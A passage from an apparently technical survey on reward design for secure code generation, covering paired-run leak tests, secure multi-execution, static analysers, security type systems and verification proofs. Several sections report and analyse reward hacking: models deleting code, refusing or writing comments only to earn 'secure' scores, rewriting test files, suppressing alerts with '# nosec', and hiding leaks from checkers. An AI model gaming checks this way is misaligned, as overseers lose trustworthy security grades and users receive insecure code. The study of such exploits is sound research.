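Pasqua and colleagues offer a systematic way to look for better pairs. Their framework covers requirements of the form "if k runs have inputs related in a given way, their outputs must be related in a given way". A hypertest input is a set of k inputs that meets the input condition, and a hyperoracle is a rule for judging the outputs of all k runs together. For noninterference, the hypertest input is a pair of inputs with equal public values, and the hyperoracle checks that the public outputs are equal.

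They also define a measure of how thoroughly a set of pairs has tested a program, called hypercoverage. Ordinary coverage counts the lines of code that the tests have executed. Hypercoverage counts combinations of places where the two runs set a public output. Their example is a longer version of the program that caused a false alarm in taint analysis:

```
if key == 0:
    log = key + 5      # A
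elif log == 0:
    log = 5            # B
elif key > 6:
    log = key          # C
else:
    log = 0            # D
    key = 1
```

`key` is secret and `log` is public. Four statements set `log`, so there are 16 ordered combinations of a statement in one run and a statement in the other. Most of them cannot reveal a leak:

- Order does not matter, which leaves 10 combinations.
- A and B always produce 5, and D always produces 0. This rules out AA, AB, BB and DD, since both runs would give the same result.
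- B requires `log` to start at 0, while C and D require it to start at something else. Two runs with the same public input therefore cannot combine B with C or D.

The four combinations worth trying are AC, AD, CC and CD. For instance, if `log` starts at 6, a run with `key` = 0 goes through A and ends with 5, while a run with `key` = 1 goes through D and ends with 0. (The paper's text gives the second result as 1, but its code produces 0.) In `reset_leaky`, the same reasoning leaves one combination, with "link sent" in one run and "no such account" in the other.

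No program can work out exactly which combinations are useless, so Pasqua and colleagues use approximations to remove some of them. Two tools then search for pairs. HyperFuzz draws them at random, always with equal public values. HyperEvo uses an evolutionary search that keeps the pairs closest to an untested combination, then mixes and alters them. It measures closeness partly by how far a value is from satisfying a condition. If a branch requires `key > 6`, 5 is closer than 1.

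HyperFuzz and HyperEvo were tested on 34 small Java programs, 14 of which leaked, and compared with Phosphor, a dynamic taint tracker. HyperFuzz and HyperEvo could each call a program 2,000 times.

| Tool | Leaks found | False alarms on 20 secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphor | 9 of 14 | 1 |
| HyperFuzz | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| HyperEvo | 14 of 14 | 0 |

The two leaks that HyperFuzz missed occur only when the secret has particular values. Phosphor missed both of these and three others in which the secret affects the output only through control flow. Its false alarm was on a program that computes with a secret but then discards the part of the result that holds it.

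A reward benefits from having no false alarms. HyperFuzz and HyperEvo report a leak only when they have two actual runs that differ, so the reward cannot penalize a secure deterministic program if the sandbox resets properly. Their detection rates may not carry over to generated code, because Pasqua and colleagues could use only programs without features such as exceptions, and the benchmark's leaks were not designed to hide from tests.

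High coverage does not prove that a program is secure either. Consider a reset function that adds a number to its reply:

```
return 200, "request received, code " + str(len(accounts) // 65536)
```

Every pair of runs covers the only statement that sets the reply, but the replies differ only if the two tables fall on different sides of a multiple of 65,536. Covering the right combination is necessary but not sufficient for finding a leak. In the experiments, coverage correlated with finding the leak in all 14 leaky programs, though the correlation ranged from 0.13 to 1.

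DifFuzz guides its search by resource use as well as coverage, which can uncover rare triggers. Two static analysers had judged one program in its evaluation safe, but DifFuzz found a pair of runs whose instruction counts differed by more than a billion. One of the secrets was the largest integer that Java can store, and adding 10 to it wrapped around to a negative number, so the program skipped its loops. The search took less than 20 seconds on average to find a first difference.

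Reading the program can be more effective than searching blindly. If the code contains `if account_count == 48213`, a person or a second language model can test tables with 48,213 and 48,214 accounts. Symbolic execution automates this. It runs the program on symbols instead of actual values, collects the conditions along each path, and uses a constraint solver to find inputs that satisfy them. Kinder points out that an existing symbolic execution tool can produce pairs if it is given a self-composed program, which runs two renamed copies of the code one after the other. Any input that makes the copies disagree contains a failing pair.

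Symbolic execution can also handle some requirements that no sample of runs can refute, such as generalized noninterference. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) combines a search for a run with a second search that encodes the claim that no matching run exists. Its example is a voting program that should treat two candidates, A and B, alike. A mistyped line sets B's count to A's count plus one, so every vote for B puts B in the lead. Equal treatment would require another run with the two counts exchanged, and the method shows that there is none. The prototype examined runs up to a limited length and found violations in a set of test programs within seconds.

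These searches fail to trigger some leaks. If a program leaks only when a cryptographic hash of the account table equals a certain value, an evolutionary search cannot use near misses to tell which changes would bring it closer, and a constraint solver cannot realistically reverse the hash. Someone reading the code would still notice the suspicious branch, but might be unable to construct a table that triggers it.

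### What a model could learn from the penalty

A paired-run reward will favour secure programs, but it will also favour leaks that the pairs miss. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows by how much. Suppose that for every 1,000 secure reset functions, a model initially writes 3,000 like `reset_leaky` and one that leaks for a single secret in 65,536. All of them pass the unit tests. Each program faces 1,000 random pairs, plus a few with the address in only one table, and any difference reduces its reward from 1 to 0. With β = 0.1, training changes the numbers as follows:

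| Kind of program | Average reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Like `reset_leaky` | 0 | 3,000 | 0.14 |
| Rare leak | 0.97 | 1 | 0.74 |

Leaky programs almost disappear, a large improvement over the unit-test reward. But about five in six of those that remain are now of the kind that the test usually misses. An evaluator who measures progress with the same random pairs would therefore underestimate how many leaky programs are left.

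In this example, the model gains nothing by writing rare leaks, which survive only because they seldom trigger the penalty. The model does gain if a unit test rewards a leak. Suppose one test still requires the reply "no such account" for bo@example.org, while the paired tests use other addresses. A function that gives Bo the required reply and everyone else a neutral one passes every test. The designer has required both a leak and no leaks, and a special case for Bo's address is the easiest way to pass both sets of tests.

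Programs might also detect that they are being tested. A sandbox with a fixed clock, a tiny account table and addresses that all end in "example.org" looks unlike a real website. Models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments learned to rewrite test files when this raised their reward, so programs that behave differently under test are a reasonable concern. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a code-writing model on paired runs, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

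Some precautions are easy to add. The software can draw new secrets for every program and keep them hidden from the model. It can also turn each unit test into a paired test by keeping the address and changing the table, which would expose the special case for Bo. A separate evaluation should use a different search method from the one in the reward, so that it may catch leaks the reward missed. Even with these precautions, the tests cover only a sample of pairs, so certainty about all pairs requires a proof.

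### Preventing the leak when the program runs

Developers can also run a program in a way that stops its leaks without finding them. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, propose running it once for each security level. With two levels, one copy receives the real secrets, but the system discards its public outputs. The other copy receives default values instead, and the public sees only its outputs. The two-call wrapper around the reset function, mentioned earlier, works this way, with an empty account table as the default value.

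The sampling limit does not apply here, because the copy of the program that writes the reply never receives the secret. Even a program that leaks for only one secret in 65,536 cannot reveal it. Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, in *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation*, obtain the same effect by rewriting the program. They describe the technique as sound, meaning the rewritten program always satisfies noninterference, and precise, meaning programs that were already secure behave as before.

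*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that methods of this kind change the behaviour of insecure programs without warning, because detecting violations precisely is impossible. Under the wrapper, `reset_leaky` returns the same reply to every caller, that there is no such account, which is secure but wrong for people whose reset link is already on its way.

Secure programs behave the same with and without multi-execution, so a developer can test for leaks by comparing the program's normal reply with its reply under the wrapper. Any difference proves a leak. This amounts to a paired run in which one of the secrets is always the default value. A training reward could use the comparison on test inputs, and the deployed website could keep the wrapper for inputs the tests missed.

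Some programs have to reveal something about a secret. A login function must indicate whether the password was right, but a copy run with a default password would reject nearly everyone. In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld extend the technique to allow such releases, which the developer has to specify.

Running two copies also takes roughly twice the computation, and more levels require more computation. If a website must keep each customer's data secret from every other customer, each customer is a separate level. If the wrapper waits for both copies before it replies, the delay may reveal whether the secret copy queued a mail. Sending the public reply before starting the secret copy avoids this, at least for a single request on a machine that is not busy with other requests.

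## Using static analysers and security type checkers as the reward

A static analyser examines a program's text without running it. The text determines every run, so an analyser can in principle rule out leaks for all secrets at once, including a leak that appears for only one secret in 65,536. But because noninterference is undecidable, an analyser that always gives a verdict must either accept some leaky programs or reject some secure ones. Most of the analysers in published training experiments accept some leaky programs, probably including `reset_leaky`.

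### Patterns and data flows

The simplest analysers look for code that is known to be risky. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) describes two that are common for Python. Bandit parses a program into a syntax tree and runs security checks on it. Semgrep compares the code with rules that look like code. Both can flag a call to `eval`, which executes arbitrary text as code. But `reset_leaky` contains a table lookup, a function call and two return statements, and none of these is risky in itself. A designer could write a rule against the words "no such account", but a model could phrase the same reply in many other ways.

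Taint analysis checks whether data can flow from a source, where sensitive or untrusted data enter the program, to a sink, which such data should not reach. The designer lists the sources and sinks. Static taint analysis covers every path through the code, while the dynamic version follows a single run. For SQL injection, the source is user input and the sink is the database call. For the reset function, the source would be the account table and the sink the reply.

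Even with the right source and sink, an analysis that tracks only values would miss the leak in `reset_leaky`. Both replies are fixed strings, so no data from the table enters them. The table only determines which string the function returns, which is known as an implicit flow.

### A typing rule that covers branches

Security type systems handle implicit flows by labelling positions in the program as well as data. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine proved for a small programming language that every program their rules accept satisfies noninterference.

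Each variable gets a label, L for public or H for secret, and L counts as lower than H. An expression takes the highest label among its variables, and a constant is L. The checker also maintains a label called pc, after the program counter, which is the part of a processor that tracks the current instruction. It starts at L and rises to H inside any branch or loop whose condition is secret. In the notation that is now common, the rule for assignment is:

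x := e is acceptable if label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(x)

Here Γ(x) is the label of x, ⊔ gives the higher of two labels, and ⊑ means "no higher than". A public variable can therefore receive only public data, and only at a point that the program reaches regardless of secret values.

To apply the rule to `reset_leaky`, it helps to store the reply in a variable first:

```
if email in accounts:
    queue_mail(email)
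    text = "link sent"
else:
    text = "no such account"
return 200, text
```

The address and `text` are L, while the account table and the mail queue are H. The check then goes as follows:

1. The condition `email in accounts` uses the table, so its label is H.
2. Both branches therefore have pc = H.
3. Queueing the mail is acceptable, because the queue is H.
4. The string "link sent" is L, but L ⊔ H = H, which is higher than the label of `text`. The checker rejects the program.

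If both branches set `text` to "link sent", the program reveals nothing, but the checker still rejects it because the four steps are the same and the rule doesn't compare the two strings. `reset_secure` passes because it sets the reply after the branch, where pc is L again. Moving one line is enough to make the harmless program pass too.

The rule guarantees that any two runs with equal public inputs have equal public outputs if both finish. While pc is L, all conditions are public, so both runs take the same branches and give public variables the same values. While pc is H, the runs may take different branches, but neither can change a public variable.

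This argument covers every secret without sampling. Tests on random pairs missed the leak in the reset function that added `len(accounts) // 65536` to its reply, but the type checker rejects the function because that number has label H. It also rejects code whose leak depends on a cryptographic hash of the table, for the same reason.

The guarantee applies only if both runs finish, so a function that loops forever on known addresses can pass. It also doesn't cover running time, so the checker accepts `reset_secure`. A stricter rule against all conditions that depend on secrets would reject that version and accept `reset_uniform`. The guarantee also holds only if the labels are right and the checker covers the whole language. Python programs can call unlabelled libraries or alter their own variables indirectly, and a sound checker has to reject whatever it cannot analyse.

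| Check | `reset_leaky` | Secret branch with equal replies | Sound for noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner | Accepts | Accepts | No |
| Taint analysis of values only | Accepts | Accepts | No |
| Security type system | Rejects | Rejects | Yes, for the stated labels, ignoring time and endless loops |

Suppose a sound type checker is applied to the earlier mixture of 1,000 secure reset functions and 3,001 leaky ones, all of which pass the unit tests. It accepts 600 of the secure functions and none of the leaky ones, and rejection reduces the reward from 1 to 0. At the KL optimum with β = 0.1, fewer than one program in 4,000 leaks. The 400 secure functions written in a style the checker rejects almost disappear too, which does no harm when the model can write in an accepted style instead. If the checker rejects every program the model writes for a task, GRPO again learns nothing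 from that task. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a code-writing model against a security type checker.

### Averaging an analysis score with test results

The experiments that do exist use scanners and taint analysis. Yao and colleagues, whose models trained on unit tests alone became far worse at avoiding SQL injection, proposed this reward as the remedy:

r = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_function

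REAL's reward combines a quality score and a function score. The quality score is 1 if its detector gives no warning and 0 otherwise. The detector traces paths from inputs to dangerous calls and covers 18 types of weakness. The function score is the share of unit tests passed, or −1 if the program does not run. The paper describes the combination as an average, which means the weight α is ½. The model was trained on 655 tasks from SecCodePLT+ and 339 from SafeSQL with PPO, a relative of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward.

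These are the results for the 7B model, where a clean program is again one without a warning.

| Training | SecCodePLT+: works | SecCodePLT+: works and clean | SafeSQL: works | SafeSQL: works and clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 11% | 65% | 59% |
| Imitating safe solutions | 87% | 46% | 81% | 73% |
| Unit tests only | 78% | 29% | 87% | 4% |
| Detector only | 34% | 29% | 64% | 64% |
| Both (REAL) | 76% | 62% | 86% | 86% |

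Adding the detector barely reduced how much of the code worked, and it prevented the collapse on SafeSQL. SafeCoder, the older fine-tuning method, reached only 14% and 44% on the joint measure. The smallest model, at 0.5B, was an exception, reaching 46% on SecCodePLT+ with imitation but only 40% with REAL.

When security unit tests replaced the detector in the reward, the 7B model's joint score was 32% on SecCodePLT+, well below REAL's, and 76% on SafeSQL. A detector has an advantage because it can find a dangerous path without an input that exploits it. But the detector also graded the final programs, so a model could score well partly by learning to satisfy that particular detector. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain.

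The 18 weaknesses include CWE-200, the broad category for exposing sensitive information, but not CWE-204, the entry for response differences. If the detector finds no path from the account table to the reply, it gives `reset_leaky` and `reset_secure` the same quality score. Their total rewards are then equal, as they were with unit tests alone.

### When every program is clean

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, ran into a plain case of a security score that makes no difference. Their reward was

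R = 0.6 · R_func + 0.4 · R_sec

where R_sec is 1 for a program without Bandit findings and lower otherwise. R_func gives partial credit: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and up to 1.0 as more tests pass. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct on competition problems and evaluated each version on 20 prompts.

Bandit flagged none of the programs from any version of the model, so every program got the same security score of 0.4. This gave the learning algorithm no basis for preferring one program over another. The lack of warnings is unsurprising, since solutions to competition problems read and print numbers. The functional results were also modest. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of the prompts, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on only one prompt.

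The clean reports also included programs that could not run. One version wrote valid Python for only 3 of its 20 prompts, yet its security score was 100%. Sijwali and Saha found the same pattern in a larger comparison of untrained models. StarCoder2-7B had the highest share of clean programs (99.7%) but the lowest share of valid ones (20.2%). DeepSeek-6.7B wrote valid Python 83.4% of the time and had the lowest clean share (96.3%). Scanners find little to flag in code that does nothing, so the clean share should again be measured among working programs. A designer should also check before training that the scanner flags some working programs.

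### Rewards that a model can earn with no code

Three groups independently saw models exploit this during training. When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone in early experiments, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon's static analyser, CodeGuru, and its model learned that writing no code was always "secure". The team then gave full reward only to responses that contained secure code. Refusals without code received 0.8, because the training data also included malicious requests that a model should refuse.

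If a model's attempt at a task has probability p of passing the analyser, writing the code earns an average reward of p and refusing earns 0.8, so on these tasks alone, refusing earns more whenever p is below 80%. The PurpCode training also included ordinary programming tasks and a check for needless refusals, which weaken this incentive to refuse.

The third group, the team Purpl3pwn3rs from Carnegie Mellon University, took part in a 2025 contest in which automated attackers tried to extract insecure code from models. *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues, describes the team's "refiner", a second model that rewrites finished code to remove vulnerabilities. The refiner's first reward was 1 if CodeGuru found nothing in the rewritten code, 0 if it found something, and −1 if there was no valid output. The refiner soon learned to delete the entire program.

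The team went through several repairs:

- Multiplying the reward by the text's similarity to a reference fix stopped the deletions, but learning stalled because many valid fixes look different from the reference.
- A language model then rated each fix from 1 to 5 for thoroughness and for preserving what the code did. An otherwise clean program with a rating of 1 now earned 0. This worked better, but the refiner's plans and programs became longer and longer to satisfy the demand for thoroughness.
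- Penalties for long reasoning and for code of 800 tokens or more brought the length down again.

Naik and colleagues first trained the refiner on about 35,000 examples. They then trained an attacker model to write code that the refiner failed to repair, which produced another 52,000 examples. The table gives the share of outputs in which CodeGuru detected no vulnerabilities.

| Model | Balanced test set | Attacker's examples | Final tournament's logs |
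|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 16% | 60% |
| Refiner before reinforcement learning | 86% | 31% | 46% |
| Refiner after reinforcement learning | 97% | 97% | 85% |

The final refiner did not lower scores on a set of coding problems with tests, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rewrites lowered them by 2 points. The gain on tournament logs suggests that the refiner learned more than the quirks of its training examples. But CodeGuru supplied both the reward and the grades, so these figures measure how well the refiner's code passes CodeGuru's checks, and an independent test might give lower ones.

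### Learned vulnerability detectors

A designer can also train a language model to recognise vulnerable code and use its output as the reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary analysers are too slow for this purpose, cover too few weaknesses, and often need code that compiles. The point about speed is disputable, because in the PurpCode project CodeGuru processed thousands of snippets in less than a minute by checking them in batches.

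SecCoderX, the system of Wu and colleagues, uses a detector with 8 billion parameters, trained on real vulnerabilities and their fixes. During training, the detector is given the type of weakness each task is likely to provoke, which makes its job easier than an open-ended search. On four detection benchmarks, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but 41% of its alarms were false. That was slightly better overall than GPT-4.1.

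SecCoderX uses no unit tests. It compares each program with the one that the untrained model writes for the same task:

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

Here r_fmt is 1 for correct formatting, and r_vul is 2 if the detector finds the program secure and 0 otherwise. r_len is 1 if the length is between 30% below and 50% above the original, and falls to −2 for larger departures. r_ast, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are.

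A correctly formatted program that the detector finds secure and whose structure is identical to the original scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8. An insecure program of similar length scores 2. An empty program inside the right formatting scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so deleting the code no longer raises the reward. But similarity to earlier code is a poor substitute for tests, because if the original program did not work, a copy of its structure may not work either.

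Wu and colleagues evaluated the results with CyberSecEval, which scans the code's text for insecure patterns, and with CWEval, which runs attack tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they included two older training methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, in the comparison.

| Model | Safe in CyberSecEval | Safe in CWEval | Functional score in CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.5% | 33.6% | 60.2% |
| ProSec | 69.3% | 27.4% | 48.6% |
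| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| SecCoderX | 69.4% | 38.7% | 56.1% |

All three methods improved the scanner results by 6 to 8 points, but two of them made the model's code less safe under attack. Some of this loss probably comes from programs that no longer work at all, but the scanner results alone would not have shown it. SecCoderX improved on both measures, gaining 5 points in CWEval, though its functional score fell by 4 points.

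The detector was responsible for most of the security gain. When Wu and colleagues removed its output from the reward, the average safety score fell from 54.0% to 48.1%, close to the untrained model's 47.6%.

### Language models as reviewers

General-purpose language models can review code without special training. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) set out to look for 25 major types of weakness with the analyser CodeQL, but CodeQL covered only some of them, so the study used GPT-4o to check for the rest.

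A reviewer can also use information that a scanner ignores, such as the purpose of a function. The leak in `reset_leaky` is obvious to anyone who knows why password-reset forms give neutral replies. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as software behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. `reset_leaky`, for example, never crashes and always sends the right mail. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This suggests that an inexpensive reviewer may work, but judging programs from a model trained to win the reviewer's approval is harder than finding bugs in existing software.

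Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports on Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, which had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by May 2026. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. This suggests that a strong reviewer used as a reward would seldom penalise secure code, provided the reviewed cases are typical. The confirmation rate does not measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed, which training would leave in place.

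A verdict of "secure" is easier to check when the reviewer must give reasons that a machine can test. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system in which a reviewing agent that judges code secure must write the conditions behind that judgement as assertions in the code. A fuzzer then tries large numbers of inputs to find one that breaks an assertion. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found between 34% and 370% more bugs than the best existing methods. An ordinary assertion checks only a single run, so a reviewer of the reset function would have to state its condition as a paired-run test.

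### How a flaw can survive a clean report

Deleting the program is easy to notice. A more worrying possibility is that a model keeps the flaw and changes the code so that the checker no longer flags it. Consider two ways to write the same leak:

```
reset_direct(email, accounts):
    if email in accounts:
        queue_mail(email)
    return 200, "account on file: " + str(email in accounts)

reset_indirect(email, accounts):
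    if email in accounts:
        queue_mail(email)
        return 200, "account on file: True"
    return 200, "account on file: False"
```

`reset_direct` and `reset_indirect` give identical replies to every request. A value-tracking taint analysis flags `reset_direct` because the lookup result becomes part of the reply, but it accepts `reset_indirect`. If the reward penalises only `reset_direct`, training shifts the model towards `reset_indirect`, and the number of alerts falls while the leak remains.

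A model can exploit each kind of checker in a different way. Bandit skips lines marked `# nosec`, a comment that lets developers dismiss alerts they have reviewed, so the designer of the reward has to turn this feature off. A scanner that examines only one file will miss a leak that the model moves into a page template in another file. If the model writes its own security labels, it can satisfy the type checker by declaring the account table public, so the designer must fix the labels in advance. A confident comment about neutral replies might sway a language-model reviewer, and removing comments before the review is a simple precaution.

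There are no reports of a model hiding a flaw in these ways in the training experiments above. But when the same checker supplies both the reward and the final grade, the grade can't distinguish a hidden flaw from a repaired one.

The study by Lunghi and colleagues shows how much measured security gains can depend on the judge. The researchers gave analysers' alerts to three models while the models wrote or revised code, without training them, and then assessed the programs independently. On the benchmark RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. According to a separate language-model judge, which the researchers had validated against human annotations, security improved significantly in only two. The researchers label a case "Silenced" when the alert disappears but the program is still insecure.

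The guidance helped in some cases. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, one method raised the share of RiskyPy programs that were both functional and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. It worked best where a local change could fix the problem, such as replacing one XML parser with another.

Lunghi and colleagues also found that models acted on alerts that were wrong for the task. The web applications in BaxBench have to accept connections from outside their container, but a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt included an instruction to put the task first. The exploits then failed because nobody could reach the application. An evaluator who counted successful attacks without running the functional tests would have recorded an improvement.

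Static analysers can disagree about whether a change makes code more or less secure. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared C and C++ code that ten models wrote with a plain prompt and with a prompt for a "secure assistant". With the secure prompt, the number of weakness types found by CodeQL fell from 37 to 29, while the number found by Snyk Code rose from 10 to 12.

A held-out checker is useful only if it catches flaws that the reward misses. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with security tests, Bandit and Semgrep flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. A designer who trained with Bandit and evaluated with Semgrep could therefore find that the two tools agree closely on a model that still writes `reset_leaky`, whose leak a paired-run test would expose.

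## Using machine-checked proofs as the reward

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument in which a computer has checked every step. A proof of noninterference covers all pairs of runs, including the rare ones that paired-run tests seldom sample. It can also account for what a program actually replies, so unlike a security type checker, it need not reject every program that sets its reply inside a secret branch. The hard part is finding the proof, which until recently could take experts years for a single system.

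### What a verifier does

A program verifier tries to prove that every run of a program meets a formal requirement. Programmers usually write the requirement as a contract. Its precondition states what the function may assume about its inputs, and its postcondition states what must be true when the function returns. The verifier turns the program and its contract into logical formulas called proof obligations. If they all hold, the program meets the contract on every input.

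Verifiers differ in how much of the proof a person has to write. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, passes the proof obligations to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. The most common hint is a loop invariant, a condition that is true before and after each pass through a loop. With a proof assistant such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle/HOL, the user writes the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it.

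No procedure can decide noninterference for every program, but checking a finished proof is routine. If the requirement and the checker are correct, a reward that requires a proof never accepts a leaky program, even if nobody could find two runs that expose the leak. However, it also rejects secure programs for which nobody has found a proof.

### The reset function in two copies

Many verifiers accept only requirements on single runs, so they cannot take noninterference directly. Self-composition gets round this by joining two renamed copies of a program into one. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk developed the method in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004). Applied to `reset_secure`, it gives:

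```
reset_twice(email, accounts_1, accounts_2):
    if email in accounts_1:
        queue_mail_1(email)
    text_1 = NEUTRAL

    if email in accounts_2:
        queue_mail_2(email)
    text_2 = NEUTRAL

    assert text_1 == text_2
```

`NEUTRAL` stands for the sentence "if this address has an account, a link is on its way". The status is 200 in both copies, so the code leaves it out. The copies share the address because noninterference compares runs with equal public inputs. Each copy has its own account table and mail queue, so the first cannot influence the second.

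One run of `reset_twice` contains two runs of `reset_secure`, so the assertion is a condition on a single run, which an ordinary verifier can handle. For an observer who reads replies, `reset_secure` satisfies noninterference exactly when no run of `reset_twice` violates the assertion. This assumes that `reset_secure` always terminates, since an endless loop in either copy would keep the program from reaching the assertion. Dafny normally rules out such loops by requiring a proof that each function terminates.

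The proof works backwards from the assertion. At each line, it asks what must be true beforehand for the assertion to hold at the end:

1. Just before the assertion, `text_1` must equal `text_2`.
2. The line above sets `text_2` to `NEUTRAL`, so before that line `text_1` must equal `NEUTRAL`.
3. The second `if` changes nothing except the second mail queue, so the condition stays the same whichever branch the program takes.
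4. The line before it sets `text_1` to `NEUTRAL`, so the condition becomes `NEUTRAL == NEUTRAL`, which is always true.
5. The first `if` cannot make a true statement false.

The proof needs no assumption about the address or the tables, so it covers all of them.

Suppose we do the same with `reset_leaky`, where each copy sets its text inside the branches. There are four combinations:

| Address in `accounts_1` | Address in `accounts_2` | `text_1` | `text_2` | Assertion |
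|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "link sent" | "link sent" | Holds |
| Yes | No | "link sent" | "no such account" | Fails |
| No | Yes | "no such account" | "link sent" | Fails |
| No | No | "no such account" | "no such account" | Holds |

Working backwards, the verifier arrives at this condition:

(email in accounts_1) = (email in accounts_2)

Nothing in the program guarantees it, so the proof stops here. A solver can usually supply a counterexample, such as the address ana@example.org with one table that contains it and one that is empty. A paired-run test exposes the leak with the same pair of runs. A model could complete the proof by adding a precondition that the two tables are equal, but the specification would then be vacuous and the leak would remain.

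A version with two branches that both reply "link sent" passes because all four rows of its table hold, whereas the security type checker had to reject this harmless program. The proof can also cover an observer who can count steps. Each copy gets a counter that goes up with every instruction, and a second assertion requires the counters to be equal. With this assertion, `reset_secure` fails and `reset_uniform` passes, as in the timing tests.

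### Keeping the copies in step

Two full copies become awkward when the program contains a loop. Suppose the neutral reply includes a reference number that the function computes from the address:

```
number = 0
for c in email:
    number = (31 * number + code(c)) % 100000
```

The number depends only on public data, so the reply is still secure. But in the self-composed program, the first copy's loop finishes before the second one starts, and the verifier can reason about a finished loop only through its invariant. To prove that `number_1` equals `number_2`, it needs an invariant that specifies exactly which number the loop has computed after each character. The invariant "the number is between 0 and 99,999" is true but too weak, since two numbers in that range can differ.

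Terauchi and Aiken, in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem* (2005), found that automatic tools often failed on plain self-composition for this kind of reason. They proposed merging the copies wherever both are certain to follow the same path. With one merged loop, the invariant is simply

number_1 = number_2

Each pass applies the same formula to equal numbers and the same character, so the results stay equal, and the proof does not need their actual value.

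Relational program logic goes further and puts the comparison into the rules of proof, so that nobody has to construct a combined program. Benton introduced it in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations* (2004). Its basic statement has the form

{P} c₁ ~ c₂ {Q}

This means that if relation P holds between the starting states of programs c₁ and c₂, and both programs finish, then relation Q holds between their final states. For noninterference, c₁ and c₂ are the same program, P means that the two starting states have equal public inputs, and Q means that the two final states have equal visible outputs.

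The rule for branches shows what the logic saves. Suppose one side runs "if b₁ then c₁ else d₁" and the other runs "if b₂ then c₂ else d₂". If P guarantees that b₁ and b₂ are both true or both false, it is enough to prove two cases:

{P ∧ b₁ ∧ b₂} c₁ ~ c₂ {Q}

{P ∧ ¬b₁ ∧ ¬b₂} d₁ ~ d₂ {Q}

A function with ten branches in a row, all on public data, can have 1,024 paths. A verifier that checked a self-composed version path by path would have to consider about a million pairs of paths. With the branch rule, it checks two cases for each branch, or 20 in all.

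The rule does not apply to the condition `email in accounts`, which may be true on one side and false on the other. Relational logics handle such branches with one-sided rules, which let one program take a step while the other waits. In `reset_secure`, queueing an email on one side changes only secret data, so the visible outputs remain equal, and both sides then set the same text. In `reset_leaky`, one case ends with "link sent" on one side and "no such account" on the other, and no rule can prove these outputs equal.

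Two copies of the program are not enough for generalized noninterference, because for every two runs the proof has to produce a suitable third. Barthe mentions logics for these "for all, there exists" requirements, some with soundness proofs in Rocq or Isabelle, but notes that relatively few such formalisations deal with hyperproperties.

### What TLA+ and Alloy can express

Some popular verification tools, such as TLA+, have no direct way to state a requirement on two runs. TLA+ is a language for describing the design of concurrent systems, with tools that check the design. It became widely discussed in September 2026, after the creator of Claude Code reported that a Claude model had used it to find race conditions. Wayne (2026), who has taught TLA+ for years, welcomed the attention in *What TLA+ can and can't check* but warned that expectations had exceeded what the language can express.

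A TLA+ description defines a set of behaviours, each a sequence of states. Any property that TLA+ checks must be true of each behaviour individually. TLA+ can express "no mail ever goes to an address without an account" and "every request eventually gets a reply". It cannot directly express noninterference, or that something is merely possible, such as that a player can win a game.

Wayne's example of a hyperproperty is the requirement that a phone never use more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode. Showing a violation requires comparing two behaviours with the same sequence of actions, one in each mode. A designer can imitate some hyperproperties with self-composition, but the TLA+ specification then describes two copies of the phone instead of the one the company wants to build.

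Alloy, another language for software designs, had the same limit. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) ext
ends it so that a designer can write "for all runs s1 and s2" or "there exists a run s3" directly. The example is a conference system in which reviewers recommend decisions on articles and an editor then decides. The observer is one of the reviewers. Articles assigned to him are public, and all others are secret.

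They compare different rules for the editor. The table shows whether each rule satisfies noninterference and generalized noninterference.

| Editor's decision on an article | Noninterference | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| The best recommendation for that article | Holds | Holds |
| Any recommendation for that article | Fails | Holds |
| Any recommendation for any article | Fails | Fails |

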